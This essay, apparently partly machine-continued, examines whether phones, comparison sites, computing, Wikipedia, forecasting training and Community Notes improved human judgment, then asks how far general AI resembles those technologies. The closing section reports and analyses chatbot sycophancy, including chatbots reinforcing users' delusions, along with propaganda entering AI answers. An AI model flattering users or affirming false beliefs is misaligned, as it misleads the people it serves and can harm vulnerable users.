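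The cooperatives' organisers wanted fairer prices rather than more accurate beliefs, so the improvement in judgment still counts as unintended. But it depended on years of political effort that other coasts may not have had, much as factories needed new layouts before electric motors raised productivity.

A randomised trial elsewhere in India found much less benefit from price information. In *Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers*, Fafchamps and Minten (2012) studied a commercial service that texted market prices and weather forecasts to farmers in Maharashtra. The trial covered 933 farmers in 100 villages, according to a summary by the research centre J-PAL. Farmers said the messages had influenced their decisions, and there was some evidence that farmers changed where they sold their crops, but the changes were small. On average, the service had no statistically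 significant effect on the prices farmers received.

So the text-message service designed to inform farmers achieved less than ordinary phones did for fishermen. One reason may be that most crops keep longer than sardines, so a farmer loses less by going to the wrong market. Jensen expected the largest gains from perishable goods. Another reason may be that a fisherman could use a phone to agree a price before landing, whereas a text message only told the farmer what other people had been paid.

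### Shopping for life insurance

Term life insurance pays a fixed sum if the customer dies within an agreed period. Two policies of the same size and length differ mainly in price, so they are easy to compare once someone lists their prices side by side. Several websites began doing this in the mid-1990s.

Brown and Goolsbee (2002), in *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?*, used records of individual policies and found that term life insurance prices fell more for groups of customers whose internet use grew faster. They estimate that the internet reduced prices by 8 to 15 per cent and made customers better off by $115 million to $215 million a year. Chicago Booth's *Life Insurance in the Information Age* reports that the average yearly premium for a one-year renewable policy fell from $3.20 per $1,000 of cover in 1993 to $2.50 in 1997. That 22 per cent fall is larger than Brown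 and Goolsbee's estimate of the internet's effect, so other causes probably contributed too.

Two further results suggest that the comparison sites, rather than internet access alone, lowered prices. Growing internet use did not reduce prices before the sites opened, or for the kinds of life insurance that the sites left out.

Among similar customers, the gap between high and low insurance prices widened at first, and narrowed only as more people went online. We would expect this if a few insurers cut their prices to win the first people who compared, while the rest kept charging everyone else the same. Once enough customers compare, an expensive insurer has to cut its prices or lose most of its business. Even customers who have never seen a comparison site then pay less, so part of the saving came from competition rather than better choices.

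It is also debatable whether this was a default gain. A comparison site exists to help people choose, so it is closer to a targeted effort than a phone mast is. But if its owners measured success by sales, as most businesses do, better decisions were a by-product. The benefit was small, at less than a dollar a year for each American.

### Predicting profits from share prices

Investors have more to gain from accurate beliefs than almost anyone, and they took up computers early. **Price informativeness** measures how well today's share prices predict companies' later earnings. Bai, Philippon and Savov (2016), in *Have financial markets become more informative?*, estimate it by comparing companies with one another each year. If two companies are in the same industry and have the same current earnings, but investors value one more highly, that company should earn more in future if the investors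 know something. The measure is

informativeness = *b* × *σ*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of companies' valuations and *b* is the extra future earnings that go with each extra unit of valuation. (A company's valuation here is the logarithm of its market value divided by its assets.) Suppose companies valued one standard deviation above the average go on to earn $3 more than the average, five years later, for every $100 of their present assets. Informativeness is then $3 per $100. If investors set prices at random, it would be zero.

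For large American companies outside finance, stock prices were 60 per cent more informative about earnings three years ahead in 2010 than in 1960, and 80 per cent more informative about earnings five years ahead. At one year, the increase was modest. The improvement was steady, so it doesn't suggest that any one technology was responsible. Trading also became cheaper over those years, and professional investors came to own far more of the market.

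The result is sensitive to method. In a 2013 draft, Bai and colleagues reported no improvement since 1960. They later adjusted for inflation, which had made share prices in the 1970s look more informative than they were. They also allowed for companies that had left the stock exchange and added forecasts five years ahead. These corrections are sensible, but a finding that depends on them is less secure than one that any reasonable method would produce.

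Other researchers doubt that investors became better at judging companies in general. Farboodi, Matray and Veldkamp (2018), in *Where Has All the Big Data Gone?*, attribute most of the increase in price informativeness to the growing size of the companies in the sample. Suppose informativeness is 4 for very large companies and 2 for smaller ones. If very large companies go from half of the sample to nine-tenths, the average rises from 3 to 3.8, even though investors predict no company's earnings better than before. Farboodi and colleagues found that share prices had become less informative for the average listed company.

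The published version, *Where Has All the Data Gone?* (Farboodi, Matray and colleagues, 2022), is somewhat more favourable. Prices became more informative for large companies that investors expected to grow, but informativeness stayed flat or fell for small companies and those with low valuations. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that investors concentrated their new computing power on the largest companies because information about a company becomes more valuable to them as it grows. Bai and colleagues had noticed an apparent decline outside the largest companies, but thought the comparison misleading because the mix of smaller listed companies had changed so much.

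New data sources may also have shifted investors' attention from the distant future to the near future. In *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?*, Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2024) studied stock analysts' earnings forecasts. New sources such as social media posts mostly contain information about the next few months. The researchers reasoned that these sources make short-term forecasting easier, so an analyst with limited time does more of it and neglects the long term. As they predicted, analysts' short-term forecasts became more informative and their long-term forecasts less so. The pattern was related to how much social media data analysts had about the companies they followed.

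This is almost the reverse of what Bai and colleagues found for prices. Both results can be true, because share prices also reflect the work of investors who never publish a forecast. But together they make it hard to claim that easier access to information improved financial judgment at every forecasting horizon.

Better predictions help the rest of the economy only if somebody uses them to make better decisions. People can profit from news without producing anything, as in Hirshleifer's example of the corn traders. If share prices only reflect what a company's managers already know, the managers learn nothing from them. Bai and colleagues found that prices had become better at predicting how much companies spend on research, and that this spending had become better at predicting earnings. They conclude that investors probably gave managers new information, though they accept that none of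 their tests is perfect.

People were also aiming at accuracy in this case, since investors pay analysts to predict earnings. Cheap computing made that targeted effort more profitable, as it did with data-driven management in factories, whereas the sardine boat crews did not need analysts.

### Citations after the journals went online

Scientists also want to be right, and online journals made it much easier for them to find one another's work. Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, examined citations in a database of 34 million articles. As more back issues of journals came online, researchers tended to cite more recent articles and to concentrate their citations on fewer journals and articles. Evans suggested that browsing through printed volumes had led researchers to work they were not looking for, whereas searching and following links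 took them quickly to what their colleagues already thought important.

Other researchers found the opposite trend. Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2009), in *The Decline in the Concentration of Citations, 1900–2007*, used three measures of concentration and found that citations had become more widely spread. A team at Google Scholar, Google's academic search engine, reported in *Rise of the Rest* (2014) that the share of citations going to articles outside the leading journals rose from 27 per cent in 1995 to 47 per cent in 2013. Google has an interest in that conclusion, but the independent 2009 study also found that citations were spreading out.

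The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Evans tried to isolate the effect of putting journals online, while the other studies measured the overall trend, which also reflects the growing number of researchers and journals. Citations could have spread out because of that growth even if online access by itself narrowed them.

Neither result shows whether scientists' judgment improved. If a hundred researchers cite the same five papers, they may have found the best five, or they may all have copied the first page of search results. Researchers who share a few sources are also more likely to make the same mistakes, like the voters in the example who copied a website. Measuring judgment directly would require checking whether scientists' conclusions became more reliable, which citation counts can't show.

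### Feedback, incentives and honest sources

One hypothesis is that judgment improves without anyone aiming at it when people soon find out whether they were right, bear the consequences of their own mistakes, and have nobody around them who profits from misleading them. Quick feedback lets people correct their errors, just as it helps developers improve AI fastest on tasks that are easy to check. The sardine trade fits this hypothesis well. A fisherman knew by eight in the morning whether he had chosen the right beach, and lost his own money if he had chosen wrong. A buyer might have gained by promising a price on the phone and then lowering it when the boat arrived, but both sides told Jensen that this was extremely rare, because traders needed a good reputation.

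The table applies the hypothesis to other cases. The classifications are rough.

| Decision or belief | Quick feedback? | Do people pay for their own mistakes? | Does anyone profit from misleading them? | Did it improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where fishermen in Kerala land | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes, greatly |
| Which term life policy Americans buy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What large companies will earn in five years | No | Mostly | Yes | Probably |
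| What large companies will earn in one year | Fairly quick | Mostly | Yes | A little |
| Where farmers in Maharashtra sell | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Not detectably |
| What American voters know about politics | No | Hardly at all | Yes | No |

Only the fishermen and the voters fit the pattern neatly. Life insurance prices fell even though most customers outlive a term policy and never learn whether they overpaid, and expensive insurers profit from their ignorance. The farmers, by contrast, had quick feedback and their own money at stake but gained nothing measurable.

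Share prices are also awkward for the hypothesis, because their informativeness rose most at the longest range, where feedback is slowest. One possible reply is that investors don't have to wait five years to profit from a good forecast, since the price will rise as soon as other investors agree with them. Another is that a company's current earnings already predict next year's quite well, which left less room for improvement at short range. Both replies are plausible, but they make the hypothesis harder to refute.

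The condition that people bear the consequences of their own mistakes holds up best. It was at least mostly true in every case where judgment improved, although the farmers show that it isn't enough. Feedback seems to matter less than expected, perhaps because a good comparison can replace it. A customer who sees two quotes for the same policy on one screen doesn't need years of experience to know which is cheaper. The fishermen also got a price from each buyer, a short answer they could use immediately. This matches the earlier prediction that people with limited attention gain most when a tool replaces a long search with a short answer.

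People also have to be free to act on the answer. Cooperatives had given many fishermen in Kerala that freedom, and an insurance customer can buy from any company that will accept them. Some of the farmers in Maharashtra may have had no practical way to reach a better market, though the trial's main results don't establish this.

This revised explanation fits the cases partly because it was built from them. There are only a few cases, and the fish markets and insurance sites are well known because their results were striking. A fairer test would choose a dozen newly connected markets in advance, use these conditions to predict which would improve, and then measure them all.

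## Where judgment improved because someone aimed at it, what did the work?

Economists and meteorologists both got much faster computers between the 1970s and the 2010s. Economists' forecasts barely improved, but weather forecasts got steadily better. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) puts the gain at about one extra day per decade. A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (ThatsMaths, 2020) reports that one-week forecasts had become about as good as three-day forecasts were in 1980.

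Computers were indispensable to this. Early in the twentieth century, scientists proposed using the laws of physics to calculate future weather from present weather, but nobody could do the sums fast enough. A team in Princeton ran a simplified version on a computer in 1950, and forecasters in Stockholm made the first real-time forecasts in 1954. Forecasters couldn't use the full equations until the supercomputers of the 1970s. Since the 1980s, computing power has grown about tenfold every five years, or about a hundredfold in the decade it has taken to gain each extra day of forecast.

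Until the late 1990s, weather forecasts were clearly worse for the southern hemisphere, which is mostly ocean and has few weather stations, than for the northern. They caught up after researchers had spent more than ten years developing a better way to combine satellite measurements with a model's own estimate of the current weather. Computing alone could not make the southern forecasts as good, because the same global models, on the same machines, produce forecasts for both hemispheres. Having the data wasn't enough either, since satellites had been supplying large amounts of it since the 1980s.

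Forecasters also find out every day how wrong they were, and can look for the cause. In February 2014, a six-day forecast for Europe had large errors. Researchers traced them to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they reran the forecast with that area corrected, about half the error over Europe disappeared.

Bauer and colleagues say it is hard to divide the credit among better models, better methods and more observations, because each makes the others more useful. The contrast with economics doesn't prove that effort made the difference. Economists check their forecasts too, but they don't have reliable equations for an economy, and a country may have only one recession a decade to learn from.

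AI has recently brought another jump in the accuracy of weather forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which is funded by its member governments, introduced an AI model in February 2025. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that its errors are typically 5 to 15 per cent lower than those of the centre's physics-based model. For rain and snow, the AI model can forecast half a day to a day further ahead with the same accuracy, a gain that would have taken five to ten years at the old rate of progress. But it tends to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physics-based model indispensable for fine detail.

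AI also predicts hurricane tracks well. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Google DeepMind's model had predicted the year's storm tracks more accurately than the official American forecasts. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the following month the model correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would reach the Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially predicted Louisiana.

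These models use a general method, machine learning, but they learned from decades of weather records that meteorologists had compiled. Most also start from the same estimate of current conditions as the physics-based models. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an AI system that doesn't use this estimate but still needs the observations. Because meteorologists already scored every forecast, they could soon tell that the new models were better.

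### Forty-five minutes of training

The US intelligence community's forecasting tournament separates technology from effort more cleanly, because every participant had the web. IARPA, a research agency for the intelligence services, paid five university groups to compete at predicting world events between 2011 and 2013. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments within the winning group, which Tetlock helped lead. The group's volunteers, all with university degrees, gave probabilities for 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

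The researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from a reference class, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Team members shared news articles and criticised one another's reasoning on a website. In the second year, the researchers put the 60 best performers from the first year, whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams.

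The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 90 per cent chance and it happens, the score is

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.

If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.62. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5. The table gives average scores in the second year, grouped by when in a question's life people made the forecast.

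| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training alone reduced the score by about 8 per cent, teamwork alone by 18 per cent, and the two together by 28 per cent, from 0.39 to 0.28. On a question with two outcomes, that is equivalent to raising the probability given to the outcome that happens from 56 to 63 per cent. The improvement is real but modest, and training added nothing to teamwork in the first and last weeks.

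The superforecasters' score was half that of untrained people working alone, but the researchers had chosen them for their ability rather than at random. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams. Their advantage did not shrink in the second year, so it wasn't merely luck. A related analysis, *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), also found that the same people tended to stay good at forecasting.

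The group then combined individual forecasts with a formula that gave more weight to better forecasters and newer forecasts, and moved the result further from 50 per cent. The last step makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people start at even odds, see separate pieces of evidence, and each arrive at 70 per cent. Each piece of evidence favours the event by 7 to 3, so together they favour it by 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent, while a plain average would stay at 70 per cent.

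Forecasters using these methods could still miss events. One question asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. Forecasters thought this increasingly unlikely until December, when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44, worse than untrained people working alone. The tournament measured only forecasts, not what officials did with them, so it doesn't show that intelligence agencies or presidents made better decisions.

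### Looking at who is talking

Wikipedia's founders first tried to build a free online encyclopedia called Nupedia, in which experts reviewed each article in seven stages. It finished only about two dozen articles. In 2001 they launched Wikipedia, which let anyone edit a page and soon had thousands of articles. The web made both projects possible, and both aimed at accuracy, but volunteers would put up with only Wikipedia's method.

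Letting anyone edit Wikipedia would, on its own, have produced a large encyclopedia of uncertain quality. Its editors added rules that require a reliable published source for any statement somebody might challenge, require articles to represent the main views fairly, and bar people from publishing their own research there. Volunteers remove or correct whatever breaks these rules. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to check 42 pairs of science articles, and they found about four inaccuracies in the average Wikipedia article and three in its counterpart in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Britannica disputed the method, and the comparison covers only science, where good sources are plentiful and few people have a motive to mislead.

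Wikipedia also affects how professionals reason. In an experiment published in 2022, Neil Thompson and colleagues had law students write articles about more than 150 Irish Supreme Court decisions and put a randomly chosen half of the articles on Wikipedia. Judges then cited the decisions with published articles over 20 per cent more often than the others. An article may have helped a judge find a relevant case, or it may have drawn attention away from a better one that no student had written up.

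Wikipedia's editors try to make its pages reliable, but readers can also be taught to check who is behind a page. One method is lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar site almost at once to find out what other people say about it. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites research by Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, who found that professional fact-checkers did this more than historians with doctorates and students, and judged websites better as a result. In a later trial with about 500 American high-school students, six lessons on such techniques improved their judgment of online sources more than their usual classes did.

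Lateral reading requires only an ordinary search engine. In experiments by Aslett and colleagues, using that same tool made people more likely to believe false news stories. Participants mostly searched for the claim, and sometimes pasted in the headline. A lateral reader searches for the name of the site, which should lead to pages that the story's author didn't write. If this difference in search terms explains the different results, the gain comes almost entirely from the teaching. But someone has to teach each new class, and adults who have left school will mostly miss the lessons.

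### Helpful to both sides

Community Notes, which began as Birdwatch on Twitter (now X), needs no lessons for readers. It attaches corrections to misleading posts as follows.

1. A contributor writes a short note, usually with a link to a source.
2. Other contributors rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
3. Software uses everyone's past ratings to estimate how helpful the note is to people with different viewpoints.
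4. If the estimate is high enough, X shows the note to everybody beneath the post. The decision can change for two weeks and then becomes permanent.

The software predicts the rating that person *u* will give note *n* as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is a constant reflecting how readily people in general rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is higher for more lenient raters. The two *f* terms are viewpoint factors, one for the rater and one for the note. Their product is positive when the note suits the rater's views and negative when it doesn't. The term *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for the other terms. Without being given anyone's politics, the software estimates the viewpoint factors from who tends to agree with whom, by finding the values that best reproduce the actual ratings.

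Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1, all are equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), and *μ* is 0.3. Note A gets an average rating of 0.8 from both groups. Note B gets 1.0 from the larger group and 0.2 from the smaller. For note B,

0.3 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1.0 and 0.3 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0.2,

so *i*ₙ is 0.3 and *f*ₙ is 0.4.

| | Average of all 100 ratings | Note's viewpoint factor | Note's own term | Shown? (needs 0.40) |
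|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Note B | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |

An early version of Birdwatch recommended notes that at least 84 per cent of raters found helpful. If every rating were 0 or 1, it would have recommended B but not A. The newer method has a sound basis, since people who usually disagree are less likely to make the same mistake. But it still measures whether people find a note helpful, and people on both sides can find a false note helpful.

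The example leaves out a penalty that keeps the software from trusting a handful of ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that it works roughly as if every note began with nine extra ratings that pull its term towards zero. With *k* real ratings, note A's term would be about

0.5 × *k* ÷ (*k* + 9),

which reaches 0.40 only when *k* is 36. Laprevotte identified 178,783 notes that seemed good enough but lacked the ratings to prove it. Among the older ones, 44 per cent had received no further ratings from qualified raters after their first day. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) points to one likely cause, raters' dislike of effort.

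The notes that do appear seem to be accurate. In one study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes about Covid vaccines to be accurate. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, showed misleading posts to a large sample of its users and added notes for a random subset. Notes that the software had selected made people about 26 per cent less likely to agree with a post's claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Yet the notes made no significant difference to whether people thought the post itself was accurate. Perhaps some people accepted that the claim was wrong but still thought the post expressed a larger truth.

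Delay is a bigger problem, because false posts do most of their spreading within hours. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, analysed 1.8 million notes and found that published ones appeared 65.7 hours after the post on average. Laprevotte gives a more recent figure of about 26 hours, and ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* gives a median of more than 15. Professional fact-checkers can be even slower. During the 2022 American midterms, they took a median of four days to address new false stories. In a sample of popular false claims made during two hurricanes in 2024, ISD found that only 10 per cent ever got a visible note.

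The delay largely determines how much notes reduce the spread of false posts. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimate that a note cuts a post's later reposts by 46 per cent, but its total reposts by only 12 per cent. Since 12 is about a quarter of 46, roughly three-quarters of the reposts must come before the note. Most posts never get that far, because Laprevotte reports that 91 per cent of posts for which somebody proposes a note never show one. If posts with and without notes were equally popular, the overall reduction in reposts would be

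0.09 × 12 ≈ 1 per cent.

An effect that small would be hard to detect, and *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that introducing the system reduced engagement with misleading posts. Users who are corrected also don't seem to write fewer misleading posts afterward, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

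X could publish more notes under a different rule. Laprevotte proposes showing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of several notes X has already published. Applied to 857,256 past notes, this rule would have added 35,945 published notes. But the notes that X did publish would have appeared only about an hour earlier, so most of the delay would remain.

### Would somebody have done it anyway?

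An optimist can object that new technologies normally prompt this kind of effort. People invented Community Notes because social media spread falsehoods, and they wrote sourcing rules and lessons because the web was full of unreliable pages. Henry Farrell and colleagues note that societies also built institutions to temper earlier information technologies. If such responses are predictable, it is unfair to count them as targeted effort, because whenever judgment improves, a sceptic can find somebody who was trying to improve it.

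The definition isn't quite that broad, since it still counts the sardine trade in the optimist's favor. But the objection is partly right. If Wikipedia's founders had given up after Nupedia, somebody else would probably have built a successful online encyclopedia eventually. Still, for anyone deciding whether to work on tools for better reasoning, whether enough of this work will be done in time matters more than what to call it. A prediction that somebody will do the work gives no one a reason to leave it to others, because it comes true only if some people do the work.

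The table shows how long each effort took to appear.

| Effort | General technology | Delay | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First computer weather forecasts, 1950 | Electronic computers, mid-1940s | About 5 years | Governments |
| Wikipedia, 2001 | The web, 1991 | 10 years | An internet company, then donors |
| Community Notes pilot, 2021 | Twitter, 2006 | 15 years | Twitter |
| IARPA's tournament, 2011 | The web, 1991 | 20 years | US intelligence agencies |
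| Research on lateral reading, 2019 | The web, 1991 | 28 years | Mainly universities and foundations |

The dates are rough, and a first attempt may come long before a useful result. Even so, only the meteorologists were quick, and the computer hardly prompted their effort, since they had already wanted to calculate the weather for half a century. The others took between 10 and 28 years, which is a long time to wait if important decisions about AI will come sooner.

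Companies whose products created the problem paid for little of this work. Twitter is the exception, but it depends on unpaid contributors, a tenth of whom wrote 58 per cent of the notes that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues examined. Governments, donors and volunteers did most of the rest. They are part of society too and may respond again, but none of them has to, so their help is less reliable than a firm's wish to sell more software.

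The five cases are also ones that succeeded, while other attempts failed or didn't spread. In 1962 Engelbart called for a discipline devoted to augmenting human intellect, but nothing on the scale he had in mind followed. Most organisations still don't test their spreadsheets, although software companies worked out how to inspect code long ago. Google's warning about poor search results disappeared, and the feed rankings that Stray and colleagues tested went no further than an experiment. Finnveden observes that judgmental forecasting has not been widely adopted, despite methods that won IARPA's tournament two years running.

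The delays may be getting shorter. Meta adopted X's published algorithm in 2025, four years after the pilot, and YouTube and TikTok have tested similar features. X has let AI systems write notes since July 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. This has made notes quicker to write, but people still have to rate them. Meta publishes only 6 per cent of proposed notes, and Laprevotte reports that the company considers the system too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries.

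## Is general AI similar enough for this record to apply?

The record of spreadsheets, the web, search engines and social media is evidence about AI only if AI resembles them in whatever kept their default gains small. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in March 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that the resemblance is close. They treat large models as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, and compare them with print, internet search, markets and bureaucracies.

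Prices, economic indicators and chatbots all compress what many people know into something one person can use. When drought ruins a wheat harvest, a baker on another continent needs to know only that flour costs more. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a job application likewise draws on letters that thousands of earlier applicants wrote. But compression always discards something. Before 2008, central banks judged the economy by a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building.

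Farrell and Shalizi (2026) point out in *AI as Social Technology* that people also fight over what a summary leaves out. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that distant buyers didn't need to inspect it. Grain elevator owners learned to mix just enough good grain into a poor batch for it to reach a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar manipulation with AI. Chinese officials already manipulate the statistics their superiors use to judge them. If the superiors start relying on a language model's reports, the officials can manipulate the documents the model reads.

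Societies eventually tempered the earlier technologies with institutions such as editors, peer review and libel laws for print, and deposit insurance and financial regulators for markets. According to the *Science* article, these institutions "did not emerge on their own" but took sustained work by people inside and outside the industries concerned. That supports the case for deliberate work on AI, although most of these institutions aimed at something other than better judgment. Libel laws protect reputations, for example, and deposit insurance prevents bank runs. Peer review is the clearest example here of a deliberate effort to improve judgment.

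Some of what the article said about the limits of large models is now out of date. It said that they "simply sample and generate text and images", that making them bigger wouldn't change this, and that AI systems with truth-finding abilities were still very far from matching humans. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, rewarding a program that runs or a proof that holds, so what the models produce depends on what works as well as on what people have written. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, which no library catalogue or search engine could do.

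The article also said that models do worst on subjects that are rare in their training data or entirely new. This doesn't always hold in mathematics, but it remains plausible where nobody can check the answer. Farrell and Shalizi repeated the point in 2026 and added that a model may give no sign when it is doing badly. They also raise a problem that better models wouldn't solve. During the Second World War, America's War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones without an agreed scale for comparing them.

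### An assistant that reads all sixty reports

The older technologies mostly gave people material to reason about, whereas AI can do some of the reasoning. This difference matters because several explanations for the disappointing record depend on people having little time and attention.

Take the manager with time for six of sixty reports, only nine of them useful. Suppose an AI system reads all sixty and judges each one correctly nine times in ten. It will pass on about 8.1 of the useful reports and 5.1 of the useless ones. If the manager reads six of those, the expected number of useful ones is

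6 × 8.1/13.2 ≈ 3.7.

The figure was 0.9 without that help, and three before cheap computing multiplied the paperwork. A search engine could do part of this by matching words and links, but it could not follow an argument and notice that it fails.

AI could also make it easier to hold politicians to account. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, imagines citizens using AI agents to check what politicians say against the evidence and the politicians' earlier statements. Such checks now take time and expertise.

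Yet AI does little to change people's reasons for wanting to know things. If an informed vote is worth half a penny to a selfish voter who values an hour at £15, that voter would spend just over a second becoming informed, which isn't long enough to type a question. Voters would gain more if the answer reached them without their asking. People who go online for agreeable company would still want it.

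Rivals would have the same tools. A lobbyist who could run twenty analyses in a spreadsheet might have an AI system run a hundred, which would raise the chance of getting at least one favourable result by luck from 64 to 99 per cent. Another AI system could expose this, but only if somebody had a reason to run it and could find out about the other 99 analyses. The record of earlier technologies reflects both the effort that better judgment required and people's motives. AI differs from those technologies only on effort, so the record applies to it only in part.

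### Three networks and a handful of chatbots

A second difference is in what people hear in common. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, distinguishes communication technologies that make people's pictures of reality diverge from those that make them converge. Print made them diverge in sixteenth-century Europe. It spread Protestant ideas faster than earlier heretics had been able to spread theirs, and it let scholars compare texts and notice discrepancies. Social media had the same effect by showing each user a different selection of content.

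Network television did the second. In the mid-1960s, 90 per cent of the American televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three network newscasts, and in the mid-1970s 75 per cent still were. With so few competitors, no network gained much by being different.

Matthews thinks chatbots resemble the networks, because companies train them on similar text and they give similar answers to anyone who asks the same question. After an immigration agent shot and killed a driver in Minneapolis, people on X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whether she had tried to run the agent over. Grok said she had not, which displeased many of Musk's admirers. Matthews reports that rival companies' models gave similar answers.

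Dan Williams took the idea further in a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. Its central claim, quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), is that social media moved influence from experts to the public and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". Williams's main reason is that companies selling expert-level intelligence lose customers and risk lawsuits if their product spreads dangerous falsehoods, whereas a social media company can profit from an outrageous post.

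Williams sees a precedent in the journalist Walter Lippmann, who proposed about a century ago that societies set up "intelligence bureaus" to gather facts scientifically and explain them to citizens and officials. According to Hvylya's *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus*, Williams thinks profit-seeking companies are now realising that vision in a form Lippmann could not have imagined. Lippmann's bureaus would have been a targeted effort, whereas chatbots would be a large default gain if Williams is right and the companies pursue accuracy only because it sells. The second condition is uncertain. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* notes that developers deliberately coach their models to follow mainstream expert opinion, and some of those developers presumably care about more than sales.

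In *Power to the laypeople!*, Page (2026) expects AI to weaken experts. Page's example is Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a Covid remedy and answered doubters by pointing to his standing as a doctor and scientist. This prediction is compatible with greater deference to expert consensus, because a patient with a chatbot could defer more to what most specialists think and less to any one specialist who claims special authority.

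The technologies in these comparisons don't divide neatly into two kinds. According to The Argument, Western Europe produced 2.7 million books by hand in the 1300s and 12.5 million by printing between 1454 and 1500, and the cost fell by two-thirds within fifty years. But print also gave English a common standard and allowed governments to keep uniform laws and tax records. From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) adds that early presses were expensive, that England soon put them under the monopoly of the Stationers' Company, and that cheap popular print took another century to become plentiful. On this account, those who already hold power usually take over a new medium, and its effects depend more on them than on the technology itself.

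Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In 1961 CBS dismissed the newsman Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. A few years later, he could say the same things on television without trouble.

Television viewers also learned some politics without seeking it out, as Prior explained. A chatbot mostly answers the questions people ask, so someone with no interest in politics can use one every day and never hear about an election.

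### Flattery, shared mistakes and owners

Matthews's greatest doubt is about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whoever is using them. In the worst cases, a chatbot supports a user's delusions over a long conversation. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) contrasts reports of such "AI psychosis" with the idea that chatbots bring people back to expert opinion. Matthews suspects that only a minority of users are affected and that the prospect of large damages will push companies to fix the problem, but isn't sure of either.

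Milder flattery can mislead people too. Suppose a chatbot agrees with 90 per cent of users who are right and 80 per cent of users who are wrong. Its agreement should multiply a user's odds of being right by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which would raise their confidence from 50 per cent to 53. If the same user thinks the chatbot agrees with only 10 per cent of mistaken people, they will multiply the odds by nine and become 90 per cent confident. Elizabeth Stiff and Dominique Lazanski warn in *AI and the Future of Finding Information* (2026) that realities tailored to each user could deepen polarisation.

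If chatbots don't flatter their users, they may mislead everyone at once. The Argument puts ChatGPT's audience at roughly 900 million people a week, and says that the few leading companies use overlapping training data and hire from the same few thousand researchers. Asking a second chatbot is therefore a weaker check than it seems. As with the 101 voters who copied a website, a shared source does little harm if it is almost always right, and chatbots may be that accurate on settled facts. The danger is on questions that most experts get wrong, because fewer people will disagree for reasons of their own. The same concentration attracts propagandists, and Stiff and Lazanski say that Russian disinformation has been getting into AI answers about Ukraine.

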